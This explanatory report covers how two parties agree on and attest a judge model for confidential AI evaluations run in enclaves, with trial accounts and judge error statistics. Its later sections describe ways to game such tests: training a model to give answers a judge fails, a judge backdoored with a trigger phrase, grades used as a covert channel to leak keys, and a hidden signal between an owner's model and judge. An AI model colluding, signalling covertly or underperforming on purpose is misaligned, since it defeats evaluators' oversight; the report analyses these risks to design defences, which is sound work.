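# Choosing and attesting the judge model in a two-party AI evaluation

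## Two parties, two secrets and a judge model

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The evaluator usually gives the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). If the results show that a model is very capable at hacking or biology, its developer may add safeguards before release, such as making it decline certain tasks for the general public.

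Many of these tests involve two organisations that each have secrets to keep from the other. The evaluator owns the test questions and reference answers, and the model owner owns the weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model. In a confidential evaluation, both load their secrets into an enclave, a sealed computing environment that neither can look into, and the tested model answers the questions there. If the answers are free text, a second language model, the judge model (or judge), can grade them. It reads each question, a reference answer or rubric, and the tested model's answer, and returns a grade. Either the evaluator or the model owner could supply the judge, or they could agree on a public model that belongs to neither.

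### Why neither side hands over its secret

The evaluator's main worry is contamination. Once test questions get into a model's training data, a high score may only mean that the model was trained on the questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare such a model to a student who has peeked at the exam paper.

Test questions can leak without anyone cheating. When evaluators test a proprietary model through its API, the interface customers use to send text to the owner's servers, the owner receives the questions in readable form. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey which estimated that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million test samples from 263 benchmarks in this way. A promise not to keep logs helps, but the evaluator cannot check it from outside, and even a well-meaning owner may find it hard to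 separate test questions from other user data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models.

Good questions are also expensive to produce. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark from Scale AI, has 600 questions that experts curated and PhD-level reviewers checked. A Scale executive says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, which is why the company holds its data back. Classified data would also make a test set awkward to share, and *AViD Workshop 2026*, a text from the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions private evaluations that might include such data.

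Model owners keep frontier weights secret because the weights represent a huge investment and anyone with a copy can run the model without the owner's safeguards. Some evaluators, mostly those with close ties to the owner, get direct access to weights for high-stakes tests. But Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of frontier weights just so it could keep a benchmark secret.

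### Who has to trust whom

*TRUCE*, by a group at Microsoft Research India, is an early account of how the design of a private test depends on who trusts whom. Rajore and colleagues built a platform that supports five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Where the test runs | What the parties rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Model behind an API | The model owner's servers | The owner will not train on the questions |
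| Evaluator hosts the model | The evaluator's machines, with an open model | The evaluator will run the test correctly |
| Third party hosts both | A third party's machine, with both secrets readable | The third party will keep both secrets |
| Enclave | A hardware-isolated environment | The hardware and the software loaded into it |
| Secure multi-party computation | Both parties' machines, which exchange encrypted messages | The cryptography and, in the most efficient versions, both parties following the protocol |

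The last arrangement is the most attractive in theory because it needs no trusted machine, but it is much slower and needs far more data traffic. For Llama2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the group measured 0.0530 seconds per sample on an ordinary machine, 0.0535 seconds in an enclave and 12.3 seconds with the cryptographic method. For about 5,000 samples, the cryptographic method needed almost 200,000 gigabytes of traffic, against 26 gigabytes for the enclave. The timings for the ordinary machine and the enclave are averages over only ten samples, and the enclave's overhead varied from about 1% for Llama2-7B to roughly 18% for a much smaller model. Still, the cryptographic method took more than 200 times as long as the enclave, which largely explains why the practical trials have used enclaves.

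Secrecy also prevents the model owner from seeing whether the questions are any good. Rajore and colleagues propose a spot check. The evaluator first commits to its questions cryptographically, so it can't change them later. An auditor then picks questions at random and inspects them. If fewer than 95% of the questions were sound, the chance that 100 random picks would all pass is at most about 0.95 to the power of 100, or 0.6%. The drawback is that the evaluator has to show those 100 questions to the auditor.

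### What an enclave does

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated computing environment whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. A cloud company that removed the memory chips from its own server would find only encrypted data.

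A remote party needs to know which program will receive its secrets, and encryption alone cannot establish this. The enclave's hardware therefore takes a hash of the software as it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. The hash of the loaded software is called the enclave's measurement. In attestation, the hardware signs a statement that reports the measurement to the remote party, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The remote party sends its data only if the measurement matches the one it expects for the agreed software.

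A matching measurement identifies the software but doesn't establish that it is safe. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave with a remote login left open, which an administrator could use to change the program after the hardware had attested to it. The parties therefore need to read the code, or have someone they trust read it, before they rely on its hash.

The millionaires' problem is the standard illustration for two mutually suspicious parties. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short open-source program that takes in two numbers, outputs the name of the richer person and deletes everything. One of them starts an enclave with this program, and both check the attestation before sending in their balances. Each learns only who is richer.

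An AI evaluation is more complicated, because the code may be secret as well as the data. The owner's inference code (the program that runs the model) can reveal how the model is built, and the evaluator's code can reveal how it tests. Trask and colleagues propose partial redaction. A party blacks out the sensitive lines, and a tool in the enclave confirms that the hidden lines call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.

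### One evaluation from start to finish

The trials so far have used PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software. A PySyft evaluation begins when the two parties agree on a test and one of them starts an enclave, usually on a cloud provider's hardware. That party can switch the enclave off but gains no other privilege. Both parties then request the enclave's attestation. If their code has to fit together closely, they can first exchange mock versions, such as a dummy model or invented questions in the right format.

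Next the evaluator encrypts and uploads its questions and reference answers, and the owner does the same with its weights and inference code. Each party reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both have approved. The tested model then writes its answers, a grading program passes or fails each one, and a few more lines of code turn the grades into a score. The score goes to the recipients the parties named in advance, and the enclave shuts down.

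In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, grading is part of the "evaluation code" that the evaluator supplies, rather than a separate step. By default, then, the evaluator chooses the grader, and the owner can approve or refuse it.

### What the trials have done

The first trial of the procedure used no real secrets. In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, worked on it with staff from the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's secret questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud with an NVIDIA H100, an AI processor that supports enclaves.

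Writing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this. People spent the other 27 minutes or so coming to an agreement. The trial covered only generating answers, not grading them, so it provides little evidence of how long two organisations would need to agree on a judge.

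A test with real secrets followed in August 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary model, and AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) tested it with unreleased prompts. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy research lead, founded AVERI as a nonprofit to promote independent audits. AVERI's prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. They covered hazards such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical or biological weapons. Singapore AISI used its own prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

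OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that the evaluators could not see the weights and that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. However, part of Google's code stayed closed to inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

In AVERI's test, AVERI decrypted the outputs and its staff evaluated them, according to *Double Blind Evals* by Trask and colleagues. The grading almost certainly happened outside the enclave, since people were reading decrypted text, although the paper does not state this explicitly. It names no judge model. For the Singapore test, neither the paper nor the announcements by Isaac and colleagues and OpenMined explain how or where the responses were graded.

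This differs from AILuminate's normal routine. Under MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, the benchmark uses specialised "safety evaluator models" to determine which responses violate the guidelines. The pilot protected the prompts and the weights but left open how two parties should agree on an automatic grader and run it inside the enclave.

### Why free text needs a judge

Some tests don't need a judge model. In *TRUCE*, Rajore and colleagues score by matching. Each question has a label, and the accuracy is the fraction of questions for which the model's output equals the label. This works well for multiple-choice questions. The parties can read the matching code in a minute, and they will not disagree about what it does.

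Comparing strings doesn't work for free-text answers. If the reference answer is "cool the sample before adding the enzyme" and the model writes "the enzyme should only go in once the mixture has been chilled", a string comparison will mark the answer wrong even though the meaning is the same. The grader has to understand both sentences and decide whether the differences matter.

Human experts can grade the answers, as AVERI's staff did, but their time is costly and the answers have to leave the enclave so they can read them. The model's owner also has no good way of checking their work. In the August pilot, Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses, so it could not have regraded any answers. A judge model inside the enclave would let both parties fix the grading method beforehand and release only the score.

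The drawback is that the judge runs alongside both parties' secrets. It reads the evaluator's questions and reference answers, and everything the tested model writes in response. It does not need to read the tested model's weights, but the software that runs it shares the enclave with them. Each party therefore has to consider what the judge could leak, as well as whether it grades fairly.

An invented case shows why the second question matters. An evaluator has 400 secret questions about hazardous laboratory work, and the tested model writes one free-text answer to each. The parties have agreed that the owner must add extra safeguards before release if the judge passes at least 40% of the answers, or 160. If those safeguards are expensive, the owner benefits from a strict judge that fails vague or incomplete answers. An evaluator who fears missing a dangerous model more than raising a false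 alarm will prefer a lenient judge. The two can therefore want different judges even if both are honest. If the true count is near 160, a few mistaken grades would be enough to decide the outcome.

The evaluator could supply the judge. It wrote the questions and knows what a good answer looks like, but the owner would then have to let the other party's model grade its own model. The owner could also supply the judge, and may well have the strongest model available. But that judge might be closely related to the tested model, and the evaluator would be giving its reference answers to the company it is trying to keep them from.

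The remaining candidate is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and inspect. Both parties can try it on their own machines before the test, then fix the exact copy by its weight hash, a fingerprint of the weight files. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports experiments with an attested enclave set-up in which Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, supervises three other models. Qwen3-8B was deliberately chosen from a different vendor and architecture family than those three to prevent bias. It monitors and paraphrases text but does not grade exam answers, so the experiments support the idea of an unrelated supervisor but don't show that such a small model would be a good judge.

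The two parties may not negotiate over these candidates as equals. NPR describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between outside evaluators and the AI companies they assess, with no uniform set of rules. As long as testing is voluntary, an owner that dislikes the proposed judge can refuse the whole evaluation, so an evaluator that wants access may accept a judge it would not have picked.

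## How a judge's errors change the score

A judge model can fail a correct answer or pass a wrong one. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of correct answers that it passes, and its specificity, t, is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If the tested model really answers a share p of the questions correctly, the judge will on average pass a share

q = p·s + (1 − p)(1 − t)

The first term represents the correct answers the judge passes, and the second represents the wrong answers it passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this model to argue that the raw share of passes, which evaluations commonly report, is a biased estimate of the true share of correct answers.

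If the tested model's true pass rate on the 400-answer test of hazardous laboratory work is 30%, 120 answers are correct and 280 are wrong. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 passes 114 of the correct answers and 28 of the wrong ones, for a total of 142, or 35.5%. This is below the 40% threshold. A judge with the same sensitivity but a specificity of 0.80 passes 56 wrong answers, for a total of 170, or 42.5%. The owner now has to add the extra safeguards, although the tested model hasn't changed. At this sensitivity, the score reaches the threshold when specificity falls to about 0.84.

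Specificity affects the score more than sensitivity does because 70% of the answers are wrong. A one-point drop in the judge's specificity adds 0.7 points to the score, while a one-point drop in sensitivity removes 0.3. With the first judge, the raw score is too high when the true pass rate is below about 67% and too low when it is above that.

The 400 questions are a sample of those the evaluator could have asked, so the score would vary a little from sample to sample even with a perfect judge. The standard error from sampling is about 2.4 points. Changing the judge moved the score by 7 points, nearly three times as much. Asking 1,600 questions instead of 400 would halve the standard error but leave the judge's bias unchanged.

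### Correcting the score

If the parties know s and t, they can solve the equation for the true pass rate:

p = (q + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening tests, which have the same two kinds of error. It gives 0.255 / 0.85 = 0.30 for the first judge and 0.225 / 0.75 = 0.30 for the second, so the corrected scores match even though the uncorrected scores fell on opposite sides of the threshold. The correction adjusts only the overall score and can't identify which answers the judge got wrong.

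The parties have to agree beforehand whether their threshold refers to the raw or the corrected score. With the first judge, a true pass rate of 40% would produce a raw score of 44%, so a 40% threshold would be triggered at 176 passes if it refers to the corrected score and at 160 if it refers to the raw score.

The correction works only if the judge does better than chance. The denominator, s + t − 1, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies any error in q, s or t.

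In practice, the parties have to estimate s and t from a calibration set, a collection of answers with trusted human grades that the judge also grades. Lee and colleagues assume that the judge has the same error rates on the calibration set as on the test. The share of correct answers can differ between the two, so the parties can include as many wrong answers in the calibration set as they need.

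### Why another model's answers may not do

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested whether a judge's error rates can be measured once and reused for every model it grades. The test used answers from two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. Fiedler removed the final letter from each answer, asked a judge whether the remaining reasoning led to the correct answer, and checked the judge's verdict against the benchmark's answer key.

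In biology, the judge Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6% and its raw score was 69.9%. Correcting that score with the judge's error rates on Qwen gave 24.4%, which increased the error from about 7 points to 52. This case was extreme because the judge also passed more than 60% of each model's wrong answers. In mathematics, where the judge was better, correcting Gemma's score with the error rates on Qwen still moved it from 77.6% to 66.8%, further from the true 73.8%.

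Fiedler derives a formula for the damage. If Δs and Δt are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the tested model minus those on the calibration model, the corrected score is off by

(p·Δs − (1 − p)·Δt) / J

where J belongs to the calibration model. Suppose the judge has a specificity of 0.90 on the calibration model's answers but 0.80 on the tested model's. In the running example the error is 0.07 / 0.85, or about 8 points, and the parties would report 38% instead of 30%.

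Using the tested model's own answers removes this bias, but the estimate can still be very imprecise if the judge is poor. In the biology test, the estimate for Gemma was 57.5%, with a 95% interval of 0 to 100%. Another method, prediction-powered inference, did better, estimating 80.7% with an interval of 71.7% to 89.0%. It starts from the pass rate that humans find in a sample of the tested model's answers and adjusts it using the judge's grades on the rest. If the judge is poor, the method relies almost entirely on the human grades.

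Lee and colleagues show that the basic version of that method becomes biased if the human-graded sample contains a different share of correct answers from the test. The safest sample is therefore drawn at random from the tested model's own answers to the same kind of question. This means someone has to read some of those answers, even in a confidential evaluation. The evaluator could use questions it no longer needs to keep secret, provided they are similar enough to the test questions for the judge to make the same mistakes on them.

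### How many answers humans have to grade

To know a specificity near 0.90 to within 3 points, with 95% confidence, the parties need about

1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 384

human-graded wrong answers. Three points is a reasonable target because an error of that size moves the corrected score by about 2.5 points, roughly as much as the sampling error.

But humans have to find the wrong answers first. If the tested model gets 70% of its answers wrong, they would have to grade about 549 answers to collect 384 wrong ones. That is more than the whole test contains, so they could simply grade the test instead. Lee and colleagues examined this trade-off with seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Even with unlimited judge-graded answers, none of the judges was accurate enough to beat using the same human effort to grade test answers directly. GPT-4.1-mini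 was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for judges. A calibrated judge makes most sense if the parties can reuse the calibration set or if they want humans to read as few of the secret questions as possible.

A smaller set may be enough when the score is far from the threshold. Lee and colleagues combine the uncertainty from n test answers, m₀ wrong calibration answers and m₁ correct ones:

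variance of p ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·t(1 − t)/m₀ + p²·s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + t − 1)²

With 384 wrong and 150 correct answers, the estimate in the running example is 30%, plus or minus 6 points, so the whole interval is below the 40% threshold. With only 25 wrong and 10 correct answers, the margin is at least 12 points and the interval extends above the threshold. The group's rule for dividing the human effort gives a ratio of about 2.6 wrong answers to every correct one in this case.

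### How judges compare with human graders

Fiedler's judges had no reference answers and had to work out each question themselves. In law, Mistral Large gave Gemma a raw score of 72.3%, but Gemma's true accuracy was 33.4%. A judge with a good reference answer can instead be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, compared a judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers, using official reference answers. The judge and the raters agreed on 88.3% of the answers. The judge wrongly failed 10.8% of all the answers and wrongly passed 0.9%, which gives a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97. It tended to reject answers that were accurate but underspecified.

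Published error rates may need converting before they go into the formula, because some are shares of all answers rather than of the unsafe or safe ones. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts checked a judge's verdicts on 270 answers, and the results table gives a false negative rate of 9.6%, which is 26 missed violations out of all 270 answers. The other figures imply that about 195 answers were unsafe, so the judge missed about 13% of the unsafe ones. The reported false positive rate of 3.7% is also a share of all 270 answers, and is equivalent to about 13% of the safe ones.

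Government institutes have run a much larger comparison. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, published in January 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to bypass the models' instructions. A third model, chosen from a different family to avoid bias, judged whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Human annotators then checked its labels.

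In six of the ten languages, the judge and the humans disagreed on more than 5% of labels. The rate was highest for Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0% and Mandarin at 10.6%. Most often, the tested model had opened with a warning and then given harmful information, and the judge had accepted the response because of the warning. These rates may combine disagreement over whether a response was acceptable with disagreement over whether it was a refusal. The rate for French is 8.3%, but France's institute reports 97% agreement on acceptability and more frequent disagreement over what counted as a refusal.

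Japan's institute published the full counts for 400 Japanese responses from each tested model, so readers can calculate the judge's error rates on acceptability.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Responses humans found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, the judge caught | 41 | 11 |
| Specificity | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Acceptable responses the judge failed | 0 | 0 |
| Share acceptable, according to humans | 79.8% | 92.5% |
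| Share acceptable, according to the judge | 89.8% | 97.3% |

The judge rated both models safer than the humans did, and it shrank the gap between the models from about 13 points to 7.5. The second specificity is based on only 30 responses, so the judge may not really have been worse on that model. The Japanese annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked. If this made them agree with the judge more often, the true error rates are higher.

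Who wrote the answers can also matter. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, tested whether GPT-5.4-mini could replace a human grader. It passed on solutions written by people but failed on those written by language models, when measured against one expert's grades. The sample of human graders was small, but the result is a reason not to calibrate a judge on old student exams.

The human grades can be unreliable too. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong and Nutanong, 2026) compared how three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among three of the leading models. The models agreed partly because they all followed the majority reading of contested answers, and none of the 26 reproduced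 the minority one. On the 10 answers where the rubric was explicit, the examiners and models all gave similar grades.

This suggests that the parties should put much of their effort into the rubric. *SoK* (2026), a review of automatic grading of legal answers, concludes that a task-specific rubric improves a grader's agreement with humans more than anything else, and that validation is often limited. RAND, a policy research organisation, tested several automatic graders on essays, biology and safety questions, and its single-rubric grader's average error was 9 to 25 percentage points lower than a baseline's. For hazardous biology, the closest match to the running example, RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* reports preliminary parity with human experts but calls for a more rigorous study of the grader's accuracy.

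### Which errors each party would prefer

In a test of dangerous capability like the running example, the owner gains from a strict judge. If the tested model's true pass rate is 44%, a judge with the error rates from *Beyond Case Law* would lower the measured rate to about 39%, and the owner would avoid the extra safeguards. In a test of safety or quality, the owner wants a high pass rate and so gains from a lenient judge, such as the one that missed half or more of the unacceptable Japanese responses.

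The evaluator may also have a stake in the judge's errors. An evaluator whose reputation or funding depends on finding dangers gains from errors that make models look dangerous, while one that needs the owner's permission to test the next model has a reason to prefer errors in the owner's favour. Either party can bias the score without planting errors, by choosing from several respectable judges the one whose ordinary mistakes suit it.

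Correcting the score for the judge's errors removes much of the advantage of choosing a strict or lenient judge, because both should then give about the same result. The parties may instead argue about who owns the calibration set, which answers it contains and whose experts grade them.

### What the July 2026 guidance asks for

The same network of institutes, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has since issued guidance for third-party evaluators. An Australian government notice dates it to 24 July (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, 2026). The network's *Best Practice* asks evaluators to treat automatic grading as a deliberate choice and to validate the judge against human grades on a representative sample. It also asks them to check the judge for bias, report the uncertainty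 in the results, and consider prediction-powered inference or several judges. Evaluators who adjust the rubric or prompts should do so on data that does not count toward the final score.

The guidance sets no minimum size for the human-graded sample and no maximum error rate, so two parties who follow it could still disagree about whether a judge is good enough. It also calls for full logs of the tested model's answers and the judge's grading. In a confidential evaluation, those logs would contain the secret questions, so the parties need to decide who, if anyone, may read them after the test.

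## A judge supplied by the evaluator or by the model owner

The evaluator supplies the judge by default. The evaluator knows its own questions best, can train the judge on answers its experts have graded, and can keep the finished judge secret so that nobody trains a model to score well with it.

MLCommons built a judge like this for AILuminate, the safety benchmark whose reserve prompts AVERI used in the August 2026 pilot. The published design has no enclave, but as with any evaluator that grades other companies' models with its own judge, the companies have to accept verdicts from a program they can't examine.

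### How MLCommons built the AILuminate judge

AILuminate's judge decides whether a response violates the benchmark's safety standard. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe it as an ensemble, in which several models grade the same response and a fixed rule combines their verdicts. Some are open safety models that MLCommons fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples of this task. Others are general-purpose language models given instructions in a prompt. The benchmark's developers chose an ensemble partly because a single off-the-shelf judge might favour systems from its own developer.

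For the training examples, MLCommons collected several AI systems' responses to prompts from AILuminate's practice set and hired two companies to label them. Three human raters labelled each response as violating or non-violating, and the majority decided.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that when AI grades AI, the judge has to recognise an unsafe response better than the tested system does. They argue that this is feasible because the judge has one narrow task and its developers know all the prompts in advance. An evaluator with 400 fixed questions is in the same position, so it could have experts grade several older models' answers to those questions and train the judge on the results.

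The judge may learn the habits of those older models and then grade a new one badly. The appendix to *AILUMINATE* lists this as a possible failure and suggests checking the judge on a representative sample of every new system's responses. In Fiedler's biology test, a judge's error rates on Qwen were badly wrong for Gemma, which shows why the check has to use the new system's own output.

### The judge's error rates

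MLCommons deliberately made its judge strict. The developers can trade missed violations against false alarms by adjusting a threshold based on how certain each member of the ensemble is. They also chose a combining rule that rarely classes a violating response as safe. As a result, the judge has a high rate of false alarms, and Ghosh and colleagues consider its errors the largest source of uncertainty they have observed in the scores.

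They argue that AILuminate's grading scale softens the effect, because most grades depend on the ratio of a system's violation rate to a reference system's, and the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both. But false alarms also push the ratio toward 1. Suppose the tested system actually violates the standard in 2% of its responses and the reference system in 1%. The ratio is 2, which earns the grade "Fair". A judge that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable responses would report rates of 6.7% and 5.85%. The ratio would then be about 1.15, which earns "Good". The running example has a fixed threshold of 40% and no reference system, so none of the judge's errors would cancel out.

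The published error rates come from AILuminate's jailbreak benchmark, which measures how well systems resist prompts designed to get around their safeguards. For version 0.5, MLCommons reports a false safe rate of 17.1% and a false unsafe rate of 29.7%, which it calls "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". If the judge in the laboratory test failed 17.1% of correct answers and passed 29.7% of wrong ones, a model with a true pass rate of 30% would score about 46%.

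*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates of 16.4% and 37.9% for the newer version. These are hard to reconcile with the benchmark's own results, in which 18.65% of responses to jailbreak prompts counted as unsafe. A judge that wrongly flagged 37.9% of all acceptable responses would have classed at least that share of all responses as unsafe. The sample used to measure the errors was therefore probably harder than the benchmark as a whole, or the percentages are shares of something else. An owner who receives such error rates from an evaluator should ask which responses they came from before using them to correct a score.

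### Why MLCommons keeps the judge secret

A company with a copy of the judge could use it in its own product to block every response the judge would flag. The product would then get a perfect score even if it remained unsafe in ways the judge misses. Ghosh and colleagues give this as the reason for withholding the exact models, the fine-tuning data and the rule that combines the verdicts.

The company could also grade millions of its model's responses with the judge and train the model on the ones that scored well. Maple and colleagues warn that developers can optimise against an open judge, which raises their scores without making their systems more robust. In the laboratory test, the owner would benefit from training for low scores instead. The tested model could learn to give correct advice in a form that this judge fails, for instance by scattering the steps through a long, rambling answer.

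According to a statement carried by AIwire (2024), none of the models tested for AILuminate's December 2024 launch had advance knowledge of the prompts or access to the judge. Companies can still prepare, because MLCommons publishes the safety standard and some practice prompts. For the new jailbreak benchmark, it also publishes the stages of the grading process, the scoring rubric, the rules for what counts as a violation and the judge's error rates. Only authorised reviewers may see the component models, the judge prompts, the decision thresholds and the combining rule. Developers received 14 days' notice before their systems were tested or named.

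MLCommons keeps only the details secret. It has said that it combined and fine-tuned open safety models, so a determined company could build a similar ensemble and train its own model against it. But the imitation would not make exactly the same mistakes as the original, and the company would need to know the original's mistakes to cheat.

A model owner that has its model's answers and a grade for each can also use them to train an imitation of a secret judge. MLCommons does not offer tests on demand, which limits how many grades a company can collect. In an enclave, the parties can reveal even less by releasing only the total score and keeping the answers sealed.

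How much it matters to keep the judge secret depends on when the owner hands over its model. If the owner has to upload the final weights before it learns anything about the judge, it can't tune that model to the judge, even if the judge becomes public afterward. Keeping the judge secret after the upload then protects only later tests.

### What happens to hard cases

Some responses are too ambiguous for a judge to grade with confidence. In the first version of AILuminate, people reviewed responses when someone thought it necessary. MLCommons is now building a system that sends ambiguous cases to qualified human reviewers and tracks how much of the prompt set they have validated. It argues that the prompts that are difficult for a judge often test the most important boundaries, so dropping them without saying so would make a benchmark less useful. It also cites Messing (2026), who found that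 disagreement between judges on individual items accounted for 44% to 61% of the total variance in safety measurements.

In a confidential evaluation, human reviewers would have to read secret material, and they could easily decide the result. For example, if the judge passes 150 of the 400 answers and marks 20 as uncertain, the reviewers determine whether the score reaches 160. The parties would have to agree beforehand on who the reviewers are and on a rule for when the judge may call an answer uncertain. Without that rule, whoever supplied the judge could choose how many answers go to the reviewers.

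### What the owner cannot check

The model owner can read the code that runs the evaluator's judge, but the judge's behaviour depends mostly on its weights. If the weights are secret, the owner cannot run the judge independently or check it for bias. The evaluator could publish a hash of the judge in advance. This would let the owner detect a later substitution, but it wouldn't show whether the judge was fair.

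The evaluator also writes most of what the judge reads. A dishonest evaluator that wanted a high score could train its judge to become lenient when a certain harmless-looking phrase appears in the reference answers. The owner can't see the reference answers, so it couldn't notice the phrase. An evaluator could also train a judge to recognise one company's writing style and grade that company more harshly.

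As a partial remedy, the owner could test the judge inside the enclave. It would upload its own questions, reference answers and human-graded answers, and the enclave would return only the judge's error rates. This would expose a judge that was too lenient in general, but not one that misgraded answers only when a secret phrase appeared. The parties could also let a neutral auditor examine the judge. Maple and colleagues describe such controlled access for auditors and trusted researchers, but the one completed review they mention covered the jailbreak attack code, not the judge.

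### How much information a judge could carry out

The owner's second objection concerns secrecy, because the evaluator's judge processes all of the tested model's output. The 400 answers could reveal what information about hazardous laboratory work an unreleased model can provide, though nobody could rebuild the model from them. If the evaluator receives the judge's explanation for each grade, that explanation could repeat the answer.

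A judge could also leak information through its grades by using them as a code, with a pass standing for 1 and a fail for 0, regardless of the quality of the answers. The enclave cannot detect this from a list of grades, but it can limit how much information gets out by restricting the number of possible outputs, because an output with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits.

| What leaves the enclave | Maximum information |
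|---|---|
| Whether the score reached 40% | 1 bit |
| The total number of passes, from 0 to 400 | log₂ 401, or about 8.65 bits |
| A pass or fail for each answer | 400 bits, or 50 bytes |
| A whole-number score from 0 to 100 for each answer | About 2,660 bits, or 333 bytes |
| A 200-word explanation for each answer | About 3.8 million bits, or 480,000 bytes |

The last figure assumes six characters per word, including spaces, and eight bits per character. If the tested model's answers are also about 200 words long, the explanations could hold the full text of every answer. A pass or fail for each answer could hold only about one ten-thousandth as much, and a total score far less.

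The limit on how much information the judge can send out holds whatever its weights contain, so the model owner can rely on it without inspecting them. But the owner does need to know that the judge has no other way to send information. A short program that both parties have read should therefore sit between the judge and the outside world. It would accept only a pass or a fail from the judge, discard any other text, add up the passes and release the total at a fixed time. Without the fixed time, a judge could send extra information by grading quickly or slowly. Each run can also release more information, so the parties have to limit the number of runs.

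The number of bits leaked does not measure their value. Modern encryption often uses 256-bit keys, which would fit into 400 pass-or-fail grades. If the judge could read the key that protects the owner's uploaded weights, and the evaluator had kept a copy of the encrypted upload, one set of grades could let the evaluator decrypt the whole model. If the evaluator received only the total score, leaking the same key would take at least 30 tests. The better protection is to run the judge in a separate part of the enclave where it can read the questions, reference answers and model answers but no keys or weights.

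A tight limit on the judge's output makes its grades harder to check, since explanations are often the easiest way to spot a bad one. It can also hide the judge's uncertainty. Maple and colleagues note that their judge returns only binary verdicts, so any margin of error they calculated would leave that uncertainty out. The parties could let the judge write explanations that stay in the enclave, and show them to an agreed auditor only if someone disputes the score.

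### The case for the owner's judge

If the model owner is a leading AI company, it may have the strongest judge available. This matters most for hard questions, where a weaker judge may mark an unusual but correct answer wrong. When the tested model is among the most capable, the only models that match it may belong to the same company. The owner could also load an unreleased judge, because the enclave would hide the judge's weights from the evaluator just as it hides the tested model's.

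The advantage of using the owner's judge is smaller when the judge has a good reference answer. Comparing two texts is usually easier than solving the problem, and RAND's results suggest that a careful rubric can improve a grader considerably. The evaluator should therefore ask for evidence, beyond a high score on general benchmarks, that the owner's judge grades these questions better than the alternatives.

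The limits on output also protect the evaluator's secrets when the model owner supplies the judge. The tested model already reads the questions, so using the owner's judge puts only the reference answers and the rubric at additional risk. The owner should not receive individual grades or explanations from the judge, since these could reveal the reference answers.

Judges also tend to favour answers from their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open-weight families chose between pairs of answers, and each family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the others. Other findings are mixed, and *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own text. Such favouritism would help the owner in a test of safety or quality but hurt it in the laboratory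 test.

### A hidden signal between two models

The more serious worry is that the owner trained both the judge and the model it grades. The owner could train the tested model to mark certain answers with a signal, such as an unusual choice of words, and train the judge to fail any answer that contains it. The signal could look ordinary to a human reader.

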